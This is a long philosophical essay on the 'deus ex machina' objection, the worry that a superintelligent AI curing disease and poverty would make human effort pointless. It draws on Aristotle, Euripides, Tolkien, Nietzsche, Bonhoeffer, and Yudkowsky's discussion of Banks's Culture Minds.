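# The deus ex machina objection to AI solving humanity's problems

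## What does the objection say?

The deus ex machina objection concerns a future in which artificial intelligence ends humanity's worst hardships. Its proponents accept that the hardships would end, but argue that ending them this way would make human history worse, much as a play is worse when a god drops in and settles the plot.

Suppose a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, supplies cures for cancer, malaria, heart disease and Alzheimer's within a year. The cures are cheap and safe, and they reach everyone. A biologist who has worked on a malaria vaccine for thirty years learns about them from the news. The AI didn't use her results, and the cure for malaria would have come on the same day if she had never worked on the vaccine. She is glad, but she also feels that something has gone wrong with the story she thought she was part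 of.

AI developers forecast something close to this extreme case. *Is Humanity an Engineering Problem?* (Marichal, 2026) quotes a 2024 prediction by Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that the next five to ten years could bring "the defeat of most diseases" and lift billions of people out of poverty.

The objection takes its name from Greek theater, where a crane could lower an actor playing a god onto the stage, often to settle a plot that the human characters could not. *Deus ex machina* is Latin for "god from the machine", and critics now use the phrase for any resolution that comes from outside the action of a play. The objection compares AI to the god and human history to the play.

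### The argument step by step

Here, "rescue" means that an AI with abilities far beyond ours ends great hardships such as disease and poverty. The argument runs as follows.

1. A play is worse when its resolution comes from outside the action.
2. What makes the play worse also makes a real history worse.
3. An AI that ended our hardships would stand outside our history's action.
4. So the rescue would make human history worse in one respect.
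5. That loss is large enough to count against accepting the rescue.

Step 1 is an old claim about drama. Aristotle wrote in *Poetics* that the unraveling "must arise out of the plot itself". Step 2 applies the claim to real events. It requires only that this fault in a play also be a fault in a history, not that every fault in a play be one. Step 3 is about AI, and someone who accepts the first two steps can still dispute it because people build AI.

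If those three premises are true, step 4 follows, but it is a modest conclusion. A hip replacement leaves a scar, which is worse in one respect than having no scar, but hardly anyone refuses the operation because of it.

Step 5 is the first step that implies anything about what people should do, and the earlier steps don't support it. It is a separate judgment about how large the loss is, and it comes in several strengths. The mildest version only breaks ties between rescues that are otherwise alike, favoring the one in which people had a real part. A stronger version would have humanity accept a delay in order to take part, though children would die during a delay in curing malaria. A still stronger version holds that humanity should refuse the rescue altogether. The tie-breaker needs little defense once someone grants that there is a loss, but the versions that would let people die need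 an argument about how much a better history is worth, which the five steps do not contain.

No single text sets out the whole argument. Its parts are spread across several writers, most of whom supply only one and stop well short of the conclusion. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarizes the philosopher John Danaher's "severance problem", which is close to step 3. The problem is that automation cuts the connection between human effort and the world getting better. This connection is counterfactual, meaning that it holds when the world would be worse if we did not act. The biologist in the example has lost it, because the world would be no worse if she had grown roses.

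The argument is set in what Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, calls a solved world, where technology can meet every practical need without human effort. Yudkowsky (2008) comes closest to making the full argument in *Amputation of Destiny*. He complains that the benevolent machines in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels "usurp the role of main character", but he also wants people in need rescued as fast as possible. An unsigned essay, *The Solved World*, argues along similar lines. It grants that a superintelligence might work exactly as its advocates hope, but objects that a machine that managed people's lives comprehensively would leave them no longer directing those lives. It exempts curing disease and reducing poverty from this objection, stating that the argument "is not against relief".

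### Worse in what way?

"Worse" in step 4 could refer to three kinds of value, and the objection is much stronger on some readings than on others.

Lived welfare is how well people's lives go for them, moment by moment. For example, a child who doesn't catch malaria has a better week than one who does.

Narrative value is the value a life or history has because of how its events relate to one another, beyond the sum of its good and bad moments. For example, winning an election after years of toil makes the toil worthwhile, but winning the lottery instead would not.

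Aesthetic value is the value something has for those who contemplate it. For example, Napoleon's retreat from Moscow makes a well-shaped story for a reader two centuries later, but that shape did not benefit the soldiers who froze.

The election and the lottery come from *Well-Being and Time* (Velleman 1991), which argues that the value of a life is not just the total of how well the person fares at each moment. The politician who wins the election and the one who wins the lottery may be equally well off from day to day. But the election is a reward for the first politician's struggles, while the lottery is a windfall that the second did nothing to bring about, and it leaves his struggles superfluous. When Velleman says that a life of improvement makes a better life story than a life of decline, he means that it is "the story of a better life" for the person who has it, not that the story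 has more aesthetic value.

People who raise the objection can accept that a rescue by AI would greatly improve lived welfare. The objection is strongest as a claim about narrative value, where the loss falls on the people living through the history. If the loss were only aesthetic, the objection would be weak, because sick people would have to weigh their recovery against a future historian's enjoyment of the story.

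Velleman's cases concern single lives, but step 2 concerns a history, which no one person lives through. On Velleman's account, the biologist has lost something because her thirty years of work have become superfluous. A farmer who never worked on a vaccine, and whose daughter survives because of the cure, has no such loss. To get from lives like the biologist's to "human history", a defender of the objection must either add up the losses of everyone whose efforts the machine made pointless, which gives a real but limited total, or hold that humanity as a whole has a story that can go better or worse, apart from the stories of the people in it. The second option is a bolder claim, and examples about politicians and lotteries do not establish it.

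Some philosophers would reject the argument at an earlier step. *Well-Being and Time*, a different work from Velleman's of the same title, defends the view that narrative factors affect how well a life goes only when they affect our experience. On this view, the biologist's loss counts only to the extent that she feels it, so if she takes up roses and is content, there is nothing to regret.

### Accepting the loss and the cure

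A person can believe that the rescue would make history worse in one respect and still want it tomorrow. Some mathematicians had similarly mixed feelings in the fall of 2026, after OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results produced by its AI, many of them on problems that people had failed to solve for decades. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a winner of the Fields Medal, who cried on the night of the October release and said of OpenAI: "They have annihilated my field of research." The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz described to Thompson both enormous grief and, on some days, exhilaration.

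Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, is more welcoming of AI. Its writer sees four of the five stages of grief among colleagues but is still "extremely excited about the future of our field". The writer is personally affected by the change, as the blog's previous post was titled *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it* (FLT is Fermat's Last Theorem).

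These reactions are decent evidence that people feel the kind of loss that step 4 describes. They do not show that the history of mathematics is now worse, since people can grieve over a change for the better. Mathematics also differs from medicine in a way that matters for step 5. Mathematicians wanted to find the proofs, and much of the good lay in finding them, whereas a patient wants the cure no matter who finds it. If the loss looks large in mathematics, that is partly because there is less benefit to weigh against it.

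There may also be more left for people to do in mathematics. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) answers a colleague, Gregory Conti, who fears that AI will take away people's chances of meaningful achievement, and with them the reasons to strive. Klainerman replies that a solved problem can raise questions that nobody could ask before. He would welcome a complete AI proof of something he cared about, because he could then pick out its essential ideas and build them into a wider theory. A cured disease leaves less to do. The biologist can still study why the malaria cure works, and may find that absorbing, but children's lives no longer depend on the answer.

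She can grant all of that and still hand out the cure. In doing so, she accepts step 4 and rejects every version of step 5 that would have led to a death.

### The charge of wishful thinking

Writers who call AI a deus ex machina more often complain that people are waiting for a machine to save them when they should be acting. Anja Kaspersen and Kobi Leins, writing for the Carnegie Council, compare faith in AI to films in which a wildly improbable development solves everything at the end. They call this "magical thinking" and argue that many supposed AI solutions use data and computing power on problems that well-trained people could often solve better and more cheaply.

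The same charge is common in writing about the climate. The Irish Times (2025) used "deus ex machina" for the hope that a miraculous invention will help, and called this hope a new sort of denial, in which people admit that the planet is warming but not that new technology is unlikely to solve the problem. Lancaster University's *Why relying on new technology won't save the planet* reports research by Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson, who concluded that a long cycle of technological promises has delayed climate action. Current proposals include fusion power, machines that remove carbon from the air, and wind-powered pumps to restore polar ice.

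Friedman (2026), in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, applies the objection to superintelligence. He imagines that the machine arrives in 2035, after $15 trillion of investment, and that people ask it for a roadmap to longer and more prosperous lives. It tells them to decarbonize at once, and adds that they have had the roadmap since the early 2020s. Friedman thinks climate change is a problem of willpower, which more intelligence does not supply. He is willing to grant that superintelligence will arrive, but he denies that it can resolve the problem, since some of the damage will be irreversible by then.

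People who raise the objection grant that the rescue would come and would work. A working malaria cure would therefore go a long way toward refuting someone who had called it a fantasy, but it would not answer the biologist's complaint. The first critic thinks the stage god is unlikely to arrive, so nobody should plan on it, while the biologist objects that its arrival owes nothing to what the characters have done. Someone could consistently warn people today not to wait for the machine and also regret the manner of the rescue if it came. But evidence that technological promises delay action on the climate is not evidence that a successful rescue would spoil history.

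Progress in AI cannot answer the objection, because the objection already assumes that the AI succeeds. The two main replies are philosophical. One is that people's welfare matters more than a good story, so even a real loss to the story gives no reason to leave people sick or poor. The other is that rules for plots do not apply to real events. If so, the argument fails at step 2, and there is no need to weigh the story against people's welfare.

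## Why did Aristotle reject the god from the machine, and was he right about drama?

Step 1 of the objection is that a play is worse when its resolution comes from outside the action. This has to be true of plays before anyone can ask whether it is true of history. The idea goes back to the *Poetics*, which Aristotle wrote in the fourth century BC, decades after the death of Euripides, the tragedian best known for using the crane. Aristotle states his rule against the god from the machine in a few lines of chapter 15, but he gives most of his reasons earlier, in the chapters on how a plot's events should connect.

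### The rule and the reasons for it

Aristotle holds that a tragedy imitates an action rather than a person. He ranks plot, meaning the arrangement of the incidents, above every other part of a tragedy, including character. He considers spectacle the least artistic part and says it depends more on the stage machinist than on the poet.

In chapter 7 of the Poetics, Aristotle says that a plot must be a whole, with a beginning, a middle and an end, and he defines all three by cause. A beginning need not follow from anything earlier, but something follows from it. A middle follows from what came before and leads to what comes after. An end follows from something else, by necessity or as a general rule, and nothing follows from it. By this definition, the last scene of a play may not be its end. If the hero's ship sinks in the last scene for no reason, the sinking doesn't follow from anything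 earlier, so it isn't an end.

In chapter 8 of the *Poetics*, Aristotle adds a test for whether an incident belongs in the play. If the rest of the plot is just as coherent without it, the incident is not part of the whole.

In Chapter 9, Aristotle says a poet should relate what would happen by probability or necessity, and he uses this to distinguish poetry from history. He considers episodic plots the worst because their scenes merely come one after another. He thinks events move an audience most when they are unexpected and yet follow from one another. Even a coincidence is more striking if it looks designed, as when the statue of Mitys at Argos fell on Mitys's murderer at a festival and killed him. By this standard, a god arriving on a crane is not a flaw just because it is unexpected.

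In chapter 10, Aristotle applies the same idea to the turning points of a plot. He says it makes all the difference whether one thing happens because of another or only after it. Suppose a general insults his allies and then loses a battle. The events form a plot if he loses because the insult kept his allies at home, but not if they come and he loses because of rain.

In chapter 15, Aristotle says that characters, too, should speak and act as people like them necessarily or probably would. He concludes that the resolution of the plot must come from the plot itself, and he names two works that break this rule.

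One is Euripides's *Medea*. By the end of the play Medea has killed her husband Jason's new bride, the bride's father and her own two sons. In *The Medea of Euripides* she says she will kill the children quickly and then leave Corinth, but she has no obvious way to do it. The king of Athens has promised her refuge only if she can reach Athens by herself. Then she appears above the house in a chariot from her grandfather, the sun god Helios, and flies off.

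The other example is from the *Iliad*, and Sententiae Antiquae's *Against the Deus ex Machina* identifies it as the rush to the ships in Book 2. Agamemnon tests his army's morale by proposing that they give up on Troy and go home. The men take him at his word and run for the ships. They would have sailed if the goddess Hera had not sent Athena, who got Odysseus to turn them back.

Aristotle does allow a god to report what happened before the play began or foretell what will happen after it, because people suppose that gods see everything. Similarly, he accepts absurdities only outside the action. Sophocles's Oedipus has, oddly, ruled Thebes for years without learning how the previous king died, but those years come before the play opens. Many of Euripides's gods arrive at the end to explain what has happened, found a religious cult or predict someone's future, and doing only that would not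 break Aristotle's rule.

In chapter 18 of the *Poetics*, Aristotle divides a tragedy into the complication, which runs up to the turning point, and the unraveling, which runs from there to the end. He notes that poets often build the complication partly from incidents outside the action, but he makes no such allowance for the unraveling. A storm may wreck the hero on a strange island in the first scene, but a storm should not drown his enemies in the last. This fits chapter 7, where a beginning needs no cause within the play but an end does. In the theater, Aristotle would not have accepted one possible answer to the deus ex machina objection, that the cure for malaria may come from outside human plans because malaria did.

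Aristotle's rule against the machine permits a happy ending that grows out of the earlier scenes and excludes a miserable one brought on by a meteor. Neither of his examples is a happy ending. The chariot in *Medea* saves a murderer and leaves Jason with two dead sons. Athena's visit in the *Iliad* keeps an army at a war that will kill many of them, and it comes in the second of twenty-four books. In chapter 7 Aristotle counts a change from bad fortune to good as a proper subject for a plot. He does prefer tragedies that end badly, and in chapter 13 he blames the popularity of endings that reward the good and punish the bad on the weakness of audiences. But his reason there is that tragedy should arouse pity and fear, which is a separate objection. In the same chapter he rejects plots in which a bad man rises to prosperity, but he doesn't use that argument against Medea's escape in chapter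 15.

### Four faults of a contrived rescue

Critics now use "deus ex machina" for at least four complaints at once, and one can apply to a rescue even if the others don't.

Aristotle himself objected that a rescue breaks the chain of causes. Someone who has watched *Medea* can explain why Medea hates Jason and why she kills the children. They can say that the chariot she escapes in belongs to her grandfather, but not why it came.

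Antiphanes, a comic poet who also wrote in the fourth century BC, complained about tragic poets' lack of skill. Sententiae Antiquae's *Tragedy is Easier than Comedy* (2017) translates a speech from his play *Poetry*, in which a character says that tragedians have an easier job than comic poets. The audience already knows the stories, so a tragedian only has to say "Oedipus" and everyone knows his parents, his children and what he will suffer. When tragedians run out of things to say, they lift the crane as easily as a finger, and the audience is satisfied. Comic poets have to invent everything, including the names, and the audience hisses them off the stage if they leave anything out.

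This is a joke by a competitor, so it is poor evidence of how tragedians worked. But Aristotle makes nearly the same charge in chapter 24, in a passage that Sententiae Antiquae's *Aristotle Against the Machine* prints in Greek. Some poets excuse an absurdity by saying the plot would have collapsed without it. Aristotle calls this excuse ridiculous, because they should not have built such a plot.

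A rescue can also strain belief. Aristotle wants nothing irrational within the action, though he admits that a good enough poet can get away with it. He says the scene where Odysseus is put ashore on Ithaca would be intolerable from a bad poet, but Homer's other merits hide its absurdity. The Roman poet Horace writes in *Ars Poetica* that a spectator who is shown someone turning into a bird or a snake disbelieves the scene and hates it. He also says that playwrights should not expect audiences to believe whatever they are shown, such as a living child pulled from a monster's belly.

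Athenian spectators were used to actors in masks and sat outdoors in daylight, where they could see the beam and the ropes, so the visible machinery probably wasn't what strained their belief. And an event can be believable even if nothing earlier in the play caused it, as when an enemy commander dies of a heart attack on the eve of battle.

The remaining complaint is that the rescue makes the characters' own actions pointless. A play might show a small force holding a mountain pass for four acts to give the city time to arm, only for an earthquake to swallow the enemy in the fifth. The enemy would have died that day even if nobody had defended the pass, so the audience has spent two hours caring about a defense that made no difference.

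Neither Aristotle nor Antiphanes nor Horace states this complaint outright. The nearest basis for it is the removal test in chapter 8, which the defense of the pass would fail. But Aristotle is concerned there with the unity of the play and would advise the poet to cut the soldiers, whereas the complaint about idle deeds is made on the soldiers' behalf. Velleman found the same fault in the politician's lottery win, and it troubles the biologist too.

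Aristotle therefore supports the objection to rescue by AI less than its name suggests. The objection most needs cases where a god does the characters' work for them, and his own examples don't show this. Medea plans and carries out her revenge without divine help, and the chariot only helps her escape afterward. In the *Iliad*, Athena prompts Odysseus, but he has to go through the camp and stop the men himself.

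### Endings that break the rule

Horace loosened Aristotle's rule by asking how hard the problem is rather than where the solution comes from. He allowed a god to intervene only if the problem needs that solution, or, in the older translation on Perseus, if there is "a difficulty worthy a god's unraveling".

Horace's exception deals well with the charge of laziness, because a poet who brings in a god for a problem no human could solve has not skipped any work. It also weakens the complaint that the god makes the characters' actions pointless, since characters who were bound to fail lose no success when the god steps in. But the god's arrival still doesn't follow from earlier events, however hard the problem is. By Horace's standard, an AI's cure for a disease that had defeated every researcher would be easier to accept than its cure for one that people were already close to beating.

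The difficulty with Horace's exception is that the poet also creates the problem that the god solves. In Euripides's *Iphigenia among the Taurians*, Iphigenia and her brother Orestes flee by ship from a king who would have killed them. They have nearly escaped when a heavy sea drives the ship back toward the shore. The king prepares to hunt them down, but Athena appears and tells him to stop. They would have died without her, so her appearance should satisfy Horace, but Euripides could have left out the heavy sea and let them escape without her.

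He did leave it out of *Helen*, which has a very similar plot. Helen and her husband Menelaus sail off with a fair wind, and the king admits that he cannot catch them. Two gods appear anyway, in time to stop him from killing his sister, who had helped the couple escape.

These plays count against Antiphanes, at least as far as Euripides is concerned. Euripides was not stuck in either play, because he had already found his characters a way out when he chose to bring in a god. About half of his surviving tragedies end with a god, which suggests that he liked this kind of ending rather than resorting to it whenever he was stuck.

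Scholars disagree about why Euripides preferred the god from the machine. Dunn, in *Tragedy's End*, argues that the artificial endings are deliberate and deny the audience a settled reading of the play. On this view, every tragic ending is artificial, since a poet has to cut off the consequences somewhere to make the story seem complete, and Euripides lets the audience see that he has done so. A 1997 review of the book in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* finds this argument most convincing for *Helen*, where the neat, perfunctory ending seems accidental and morally empty, as does much of the play before it.

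The ending of *Orestes* is wilder. Orestes stands on a palace roof with a sword at the throat of his cousin Hermione, and his friends are ready to set fire to the building. Apollo appears and orders him to marry her. In *Revisiting Aristotelian Criticism of Euripides' Deus Ex Machina*, Otchere and Akinboye also defend Euripides by reading his gods as irony and satire.

This defense supports Aristotle more than it undermines him. Apollo's order is ironic only if the audience notices that it doesn't resolve anything, and people who notice that have already felt the break Aristotle described. In Dunn's reading, Euripides uses this fault for effect.

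Readers who take the gods seriously challenge Aristotle more directly. If Athenians believed that gods took part in human affairs, then a god who appeared at the end of a play already belonged to the action. In *Hippolytus*, Aphrodite opens the play by announcing that she will destroy the hero, so when Artemis appears at the end, she is responding to what another god began. In *Electra*, as Andújar (2016) points out in *Uncles ex Machina*, the gods who appear after Orestes and Electra kill their mother are her brothers, so the killing concerns them at least as much as it does any mortal in Argos. On this reading, Aristotle's principle holds, but he applied it too readily because he counted only the human characters as part of the action.

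Nicolai's *Euripides' Dramen mit rettendem Deus ex machina* leaves open whether Euripides' divine rescues strengthen the traditional belief in kindly gods or reduce it to absurdity. If specialists still disagree about whether Euripides was serious, his endings cannot show that Aristotle's rule is false, but they do show that it was never a rule of Greek tragedy in practice. A review of Dunn's *Tragedy's End* similarly suggests that Dunn may have mistaken an Aristotelian ideal for the normal pattern of fifth-century plays. Our sense of how a Greek tragedy ought to end comes partly from Aristotle and from the plays that later readers admired under his influence.

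The convention of a god arriving at the end also made possible an effect that a playwright who strictly followed Aristotle's rule could not have achieved. In *Trojan Women*, Poseidon says farewell to the ruined city in the opening scene. At the end, the captive women point out that no god is coming, which is more painful for an audience used to seeing one arrive.

### Tolkien's joyful turn

The fullest defense of the sudden rescue is Tolkien's *On Fairy Stories*, an essay published in 1947 and based on a lecture he gave in 1939. Tolkien coined the word "eucatastrophe", or good catastrophe, for the sudden joyous turn near the end of a story. He considered this turn the highest function of the fairy tale.

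Tolkien did not think he was contradicting Aristotle about drama. He says that tragedy is the true form of drama and that the opposite is true of the fairy story. *Catastrophe and Eucatastrophe*, a later study, extends the idea to Christian poetry and novels, and suggests that such a story is "tragedy baptized".

Tolkien's eucatastrophe, a miraculous grace that arrives when everything seems lost, sounds much like the god from the machine. But he says that nobody may count on it happening again, and that sorrow and failure have to be possible, or there is no joy in being delivered from them. Verlyn Flieger, in an essay of the same title, goes further and says the disaster must be imminent and believable. The turn also depends on the whole story around it, though it "reflects a glory backwards" onto what came before.

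His best example is four lines of verse from a Scottish tale. A girl sings to a sleeping knight that she has served seven years for him, climbed the glassy hill and wrung out his bloody shirt, and asks whether he will not wake and turn to her. He hears and turns. The turn is sudden and she could not have forced it, but it answers a song that lists what she has done for him. If a passing fairy had woken the knight on a whim in the first year, the hill and the shirt would have been for nothing.

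Tolkien then applies the idea to real events. He says the Gospels contain a fairy story that has entered history. He calls the birth of Christ the eucatastrophe of human history, and the Resurrection the eucatastrophe of the story that began with that birth. Tolkien had a worked-out theory of plot, and he believed that a rescuer had come from outside the human world and that this made history a better story.

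Tolkien also answered the worry that such a rescue makes human effort pointless. In God's kingdom, he writes, "the presence of the greatest does not depress the small". The Christian still has to work, suffer, hope and die, but can now see that all these efforts have a purpose. Readers who do not share Tolkien's faith have no reason to accept this as history, but they can still consider his view that a rescue from outside spoils a story unless it leaves people with work that counts.

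### Accepted and resented rescues

The critics quoted so far mostly report their own taste, and none of them surveyed an audience. Antiphanes does describe the spectators, and he says they were satisfied. Audiences resent some rescues by a god from the machine and enjoy others, and the cases suggest why.

Dominicana, a journal run by Dominican friars, attributes the irritation to the fact that most people have felt trapped and no god on a crane came for them, so they don't see why one should come for Medea. Envy may be part of it. But nobody rescues the audience of a fairy tale either, and they don't seem to resent the girl on the glassy hill for being rescued.

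How well a story prepares for a rescue explains more about whether the rescue works. Dominicana contrasts Medea with the Genesis story of Joseph, whose brothers throw him into a pit. The narrator has already mentioned that one brother is sympathetic, so the reader can see why Joseph gets out alive. In William Golding's *Lord of the Flies*, a naval officer lands on the island just as the boys are about to kill one of their own. Golding called this a gimmick, but it has a cause within the story. The ship came because its crew saw smoke from the fire that the hunters had lit to drive out their victim.

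Preparation alone isn't enough, though. Euripides mentions Helios several times before the chariot arrives, and Aristotle still objected. If a poet mentions an earthquake fault in the first act and an earthquake later decides the battle, the efforts of the pass's defenders still make no difference to the outcome.

What the rescuer takes over from the characters seems to matter more. In Euripides's *Heracles*, the hero kills his wife and children in a fit of madness and wants to die. His friend Theseus arrives and offers him a home in Athens. Dunn sees Theseus as a substitute for the god who lacks a god's power because he is human. The reviewer of *Tragedy's End* thinks this underrates the friendship, and the plot supports the reviewer. Heracles has just rescued Theseus from the underworld, and Theseus has come to repay him, so the help comes from outside the city but depends on something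 Heracles did.

The eagles in *The Lord of the Rings* show how the same rescuers can work well in one role and badly in another. Frodo and Sam walk to a volcano to destroy a ring. The creature Gollum seizes the ring and falls into the fire with it. He is alive to do so only because Frodo, and Bilbo before him, had spared his life. Then the eagles carry the two hobbits off the erupting mountain. Some readers call that a deus ex machina, but by then the hobbits have finished their task. Fans have also argued for years over why the eagles did not fly the ring to the volcano at the start. That question is more damaging, because if they could have, the walk was pointless. In a letter quoted in Tolkien Lore Explained's *The Eagles of Manwe*, Tolkien calls the eagles a dangerous "machine" that he had used sparingly.

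Step 1 is too broad, since Theseus and the eagles both come from outside and neither ruins the story. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a play is worse when its resolution makes the characters' actions irrelevant to the outcome. This covers the earthquake at the pass, and also the biologist, as long as her work had no part in the cure.

Even the narrower version has exceptions, because a writer can make futility the subject. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, Martians defeat every army sent against them and then die of ordinary bacteria. The human fighting doesn't affect the outcome, and the novel is partly about how little power humans have. But Wells seems to have felt that readers would want humans to have some share in the victory. His narrator insists that people had earned their immunity through a billion earlier deaths from disease.

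## Who has objected to rescue by machines, and on what grounds?

The people who complained about stage gods were judging plays. In the nineteenth century, Friedrich Nietzsche used the phrase "deus ex machina" to criticize modern science, and later writers have used it, or the thought behind it, to criticize superintelligent machines and a certain idea of God. They disagree about what is wrong with a rescue, but most of them would accept a cure for malaria.

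### Nietzsche and Bonhoeffer

In section 17 of *The Birth of Tragedy* (1872), Nietzsche, then a young professor of classics, attacks the endings of Euripides's plays on different grounds from Aristotle's. He believed that the god from the machine had replaced what he called the metaphysical comfort of older tragedies. Spectators of those tragedies watched a hero perish and felt, for a moment, that they belonged to a life that continues beneath the destruction of any one person. In the newer plays, the hero suffers for a while and is then rewarded with a splendid marriage or some mark of divine favor. Nietzsche compares him to a gladiator who wins his freedom once he has enough wounds.

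Nietzsche thought modern science had its own deus ex machina, "the god of machines and crucibles", by which he meant the forces of nature once people have learned to put them to work. Believers in science expect knowledge to correct the world. He objected that this faith keeps a person inside "a narrow sphere of solvable problems", where life looks cheerful because nobody mentions the problems outside it. He expected science to eventually reach questions it couldn't answer, and thought people who had relied on it would then need art to bear what they saw.

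The god from the machine that Nietzsche objects to is human science. If the biologist's own vaccine had wiped out malaria, it would have come from machines and crucibles just as much as the AI's cure does, so he gives her no reason to prefer hers. He criticizes the hope that solving problems will reconcile people to life, and someone can share his doubts about that and still want malaria eliminated. In a preface he added in 1886, he also rejected the metaphysical comfort he had contrasted with science, telling his readers to learn comfort in this world first and to send the metaphysical kind to the devil.

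An earlier passage in the book is closer to the biologist's objection. Nietzsche admires the eighteenth-century writer Gotthold Lessing for admitting that he cared more about the search for truth than about truth itself, and thinks Lessing revealed the basic secret of science. If so, a machine that supplies all the answers takes away the part of science that scientists liked best. This helps explain why the mathematicians wept, but not why a patient should object to a machine finding the answers.

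Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German pastor and theologian, also used the phrase "deus ex machina" in letters from a Berlin prison, where the Nazi government had held him for a year. Christianity Today dates the first of these letters to April 30, 1944. In *Dietrich Bonhoeffer and Religionless Christianity* (2020), a selection from the letters, he complains that religious people bring up God when human knowledge runs out or "when human resources fail". He calls this God a deus ex machina, whose job is to solve insoluble problems and support people when they fail.

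A physics book that Bonhoeffer was reading in his cell made him worry that a God who fills the gaps in human knowledge has to keep retreating as that knowledge advances. He also worried about what such a God does to believers. Humanity had come of age, he thought, and could manage science and politics without appealing to God. Preachers who wanted to keep a place for God therefore had to persuade healthy, contented people that they were secretly desperate. He compared this to an attempt "to put a grown-up man back into adolescence".

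AI reverses the worry about gaps, since a superintelligence would do more, not less, as knowledge grew. The worry about adulthood carries over better. A people that had learned to run its own affairs and then asked something stronger to run them would have given up part of its maturity. Bonhoeffer objected to a habit of calling for help, and to a picture of God that encouraged it, but not to healing. He reminds his friend that Jesus cured the sick and never treated anyone's health or happiness as a fault. In his theology, God helps people through weakness and suffering, not by stepping in with superior force, and wants them to "manage [their] lives without him".

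Bonhoeffer was in danger himself when he wrote this. Air raids interrupted his letters, and the Nazis hanged him in April 1945. But Tolkien, a fellow Christian writing in the same period, welcomed the idea of rescue from outside, so the disagreement is not simply between believers and unbelievers.

### The Culture and the extra lion

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set most of his science fiction in the Culture, a spacefaring society that first appeared in *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. It has no money and hardly any shortages, and superintelligent machines called Minds run its large ships and habitats. Its people are healthy, can release pleasant drugs from glands in their brains, and generally live about four hundred years before choosing to die. Banks writes that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless". It responds by intervening in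 less advanced civilizations for their own good.

*Amputation of Destiny* makes several complaints about life in the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels. The games are difficult, but nothing lasting depends on them. When people want something, a Mind provides it on request instead of telling them to work it out for themselves. Nobody seems to get smarter in four centuries. But Yudkowsky thinks the main problem is the Minds, and he uses a children's book to explain why.

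In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children enter Narnia, where a witch has imposed a hundred years of winter. They fight her with the help of Aslan, a talking lion. Yudkowsky points out that Aslan is the one who defeats her. Aslan had mustered an army before the children arrived and could have led it without them, so they are "just along for the ride". Lewis could have left Aslan out and let the children lead. Yudkowsky concludes that "this story has an extra lion", and he finds the same flaw in Christianity.

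He slightly understates the children's role. According to a prophecy in Lewis's book, the witch's rule will end when four humans sit on four thrones. One of the boys also smashes the wand she is using to turn Aslan's army to stone. His brother tells Aslan that they would have lost otherwise, although Aslan is the one who kills the witch.

Yudkowsky then asks whether you wouldn't prefer to live in the same Culture, with the same technology, health, lifespan, wealth and freedom, but with no Minds to take over as the main characters. He imagines a reader objecting that nobody can remove the Minds and keep everything else, and answers that this reader has admitted the Minds are "a necessary evil".

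Yudkowsky's question is a good way to isolate step 4 of the objection, the claim that the rescue makes things worse in one respect. But he holds everything else equal, so anyone who answers yes has agreed to prefer the Culture without Minds only as a tie-breaker. They could consistently switch to the Culture with Minds as soon as it offered one extra year of life or one fewer sick child.

Yudkowsky does not want to ban minds greater than ours. He would like existing people to grow in intelligence, at whatever rate is good for them, until they become something like Minds and decide what sort of galaxy to make. People created later could start out as Minds, or have a temperament that isn't bothered by being overshadowed by one. His title refers to building a conscious superintelligence that might already have settled humanity's future, which he refuses to do on his own authority. He is more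 willing to build an unconscious one, a very powerful problem solver that has no experiences and so isn't a person.

A machine can make human work pointless even if it isn't conscious and so can't be a rival protagonist. If a program with no inner life cured malaria, a biologist's thirty years of work on the disease would be just as pointless as if a conscious machine had cured it.

Yudkowsky concedes that people in need should get help as fast as possible, but he argues that the Culture's good works cannot give life a lasting meaning, because the job of preventing suffering ends once everyone is safe. He adds that the Minds could do this work faster than the human agents they employ, and he rejects "cute little roles" that any Mind could perform better almost instantly.

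The concession fits his example poorly. Yudkowsky calls it an awful thing for Aslan to have left Narnia to the witch for a hundred years. By his own rule, Aslan should have beaten her in the first week. The children would then have arrived in a free country with nothing to do, which would have made the book duller but left the Narnians far better off. Unless the children could have won just as quickly, removing Aslan from the story would harm Narnians such as the faun whom the witch turned to stone, even if readers preferred it. Yudkowsky discusses the gap between a good story and a good life in a companion essay, *Serious Stories*.

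### What his readers answered

In a long argument in the essay's comments, one reader insisted that humans in the Culture do need the Minds. The reader wrote that human civilizations keep producing people who want military glory or want to run everything for themselves, and that only something like the Minds can protect a society from such "usurpers and barbarians".

Yudkowsky asked about a Culture that would be just as good without the Minds, but the reader doubts that it would stay that good for long. If the reader is right, a preference for the Culture without Minds is a poor guide to what anyone should build. People may still lose something by having Minds around, just as someone who needs a bodyguard may wish that she didn't. But Yudkowsky can't treat the Minds as unnecessary, as he does Aslan, unless his unconscious machine could protect the Culture in their place.

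Another reader didn't care who the main character was as long as the story continued: "I will not be the main character of the story anyway". Most people could say the same, including the farmer whose daughter survives malaria. Yudkowsky asks whether "we" would like to stay the main characters, but most people have always watched others make the discoveries.

The reply most relevant to rescue came from a reader, who argued that people want responsibility for their final goals but call a plumber when the faucet breaks, without worrying about self-reliance. Nearly everyone who has malaria likewise just wants it fixed. But the reply doesn't help the biologist who made solving malaria her life's work.

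One reader recalled from memory how Banks answered this objection in *Look to Windward*. A famous composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. It easily could, but it argues that this takes nothing away from his achievement, and compares composing to climbing a mountain when a helicopter could fly you up. Someone else added that people still hold chess tournaments. Composing, climbing and playing chess are worth doing for their own sake, but developing a vaccine is not much like them.

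Yudkowsky's plan for people to grow up gradually also drew objections. A reader called Zubon argued that among six billion people, at least one will want to become a Mind at once, and that person could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. Yudkowsky suggested separating people who grew too fast from the rest, or slowing down the rate at which they experience time. A later commenter replied that this would split society into groups that could hardly talk to each other. Zubon's objection seems right as far as it goes, because if the problem with the Minds is that they leave ordinary people nothing important to do, a neighbor who becomes one causes the same problem.

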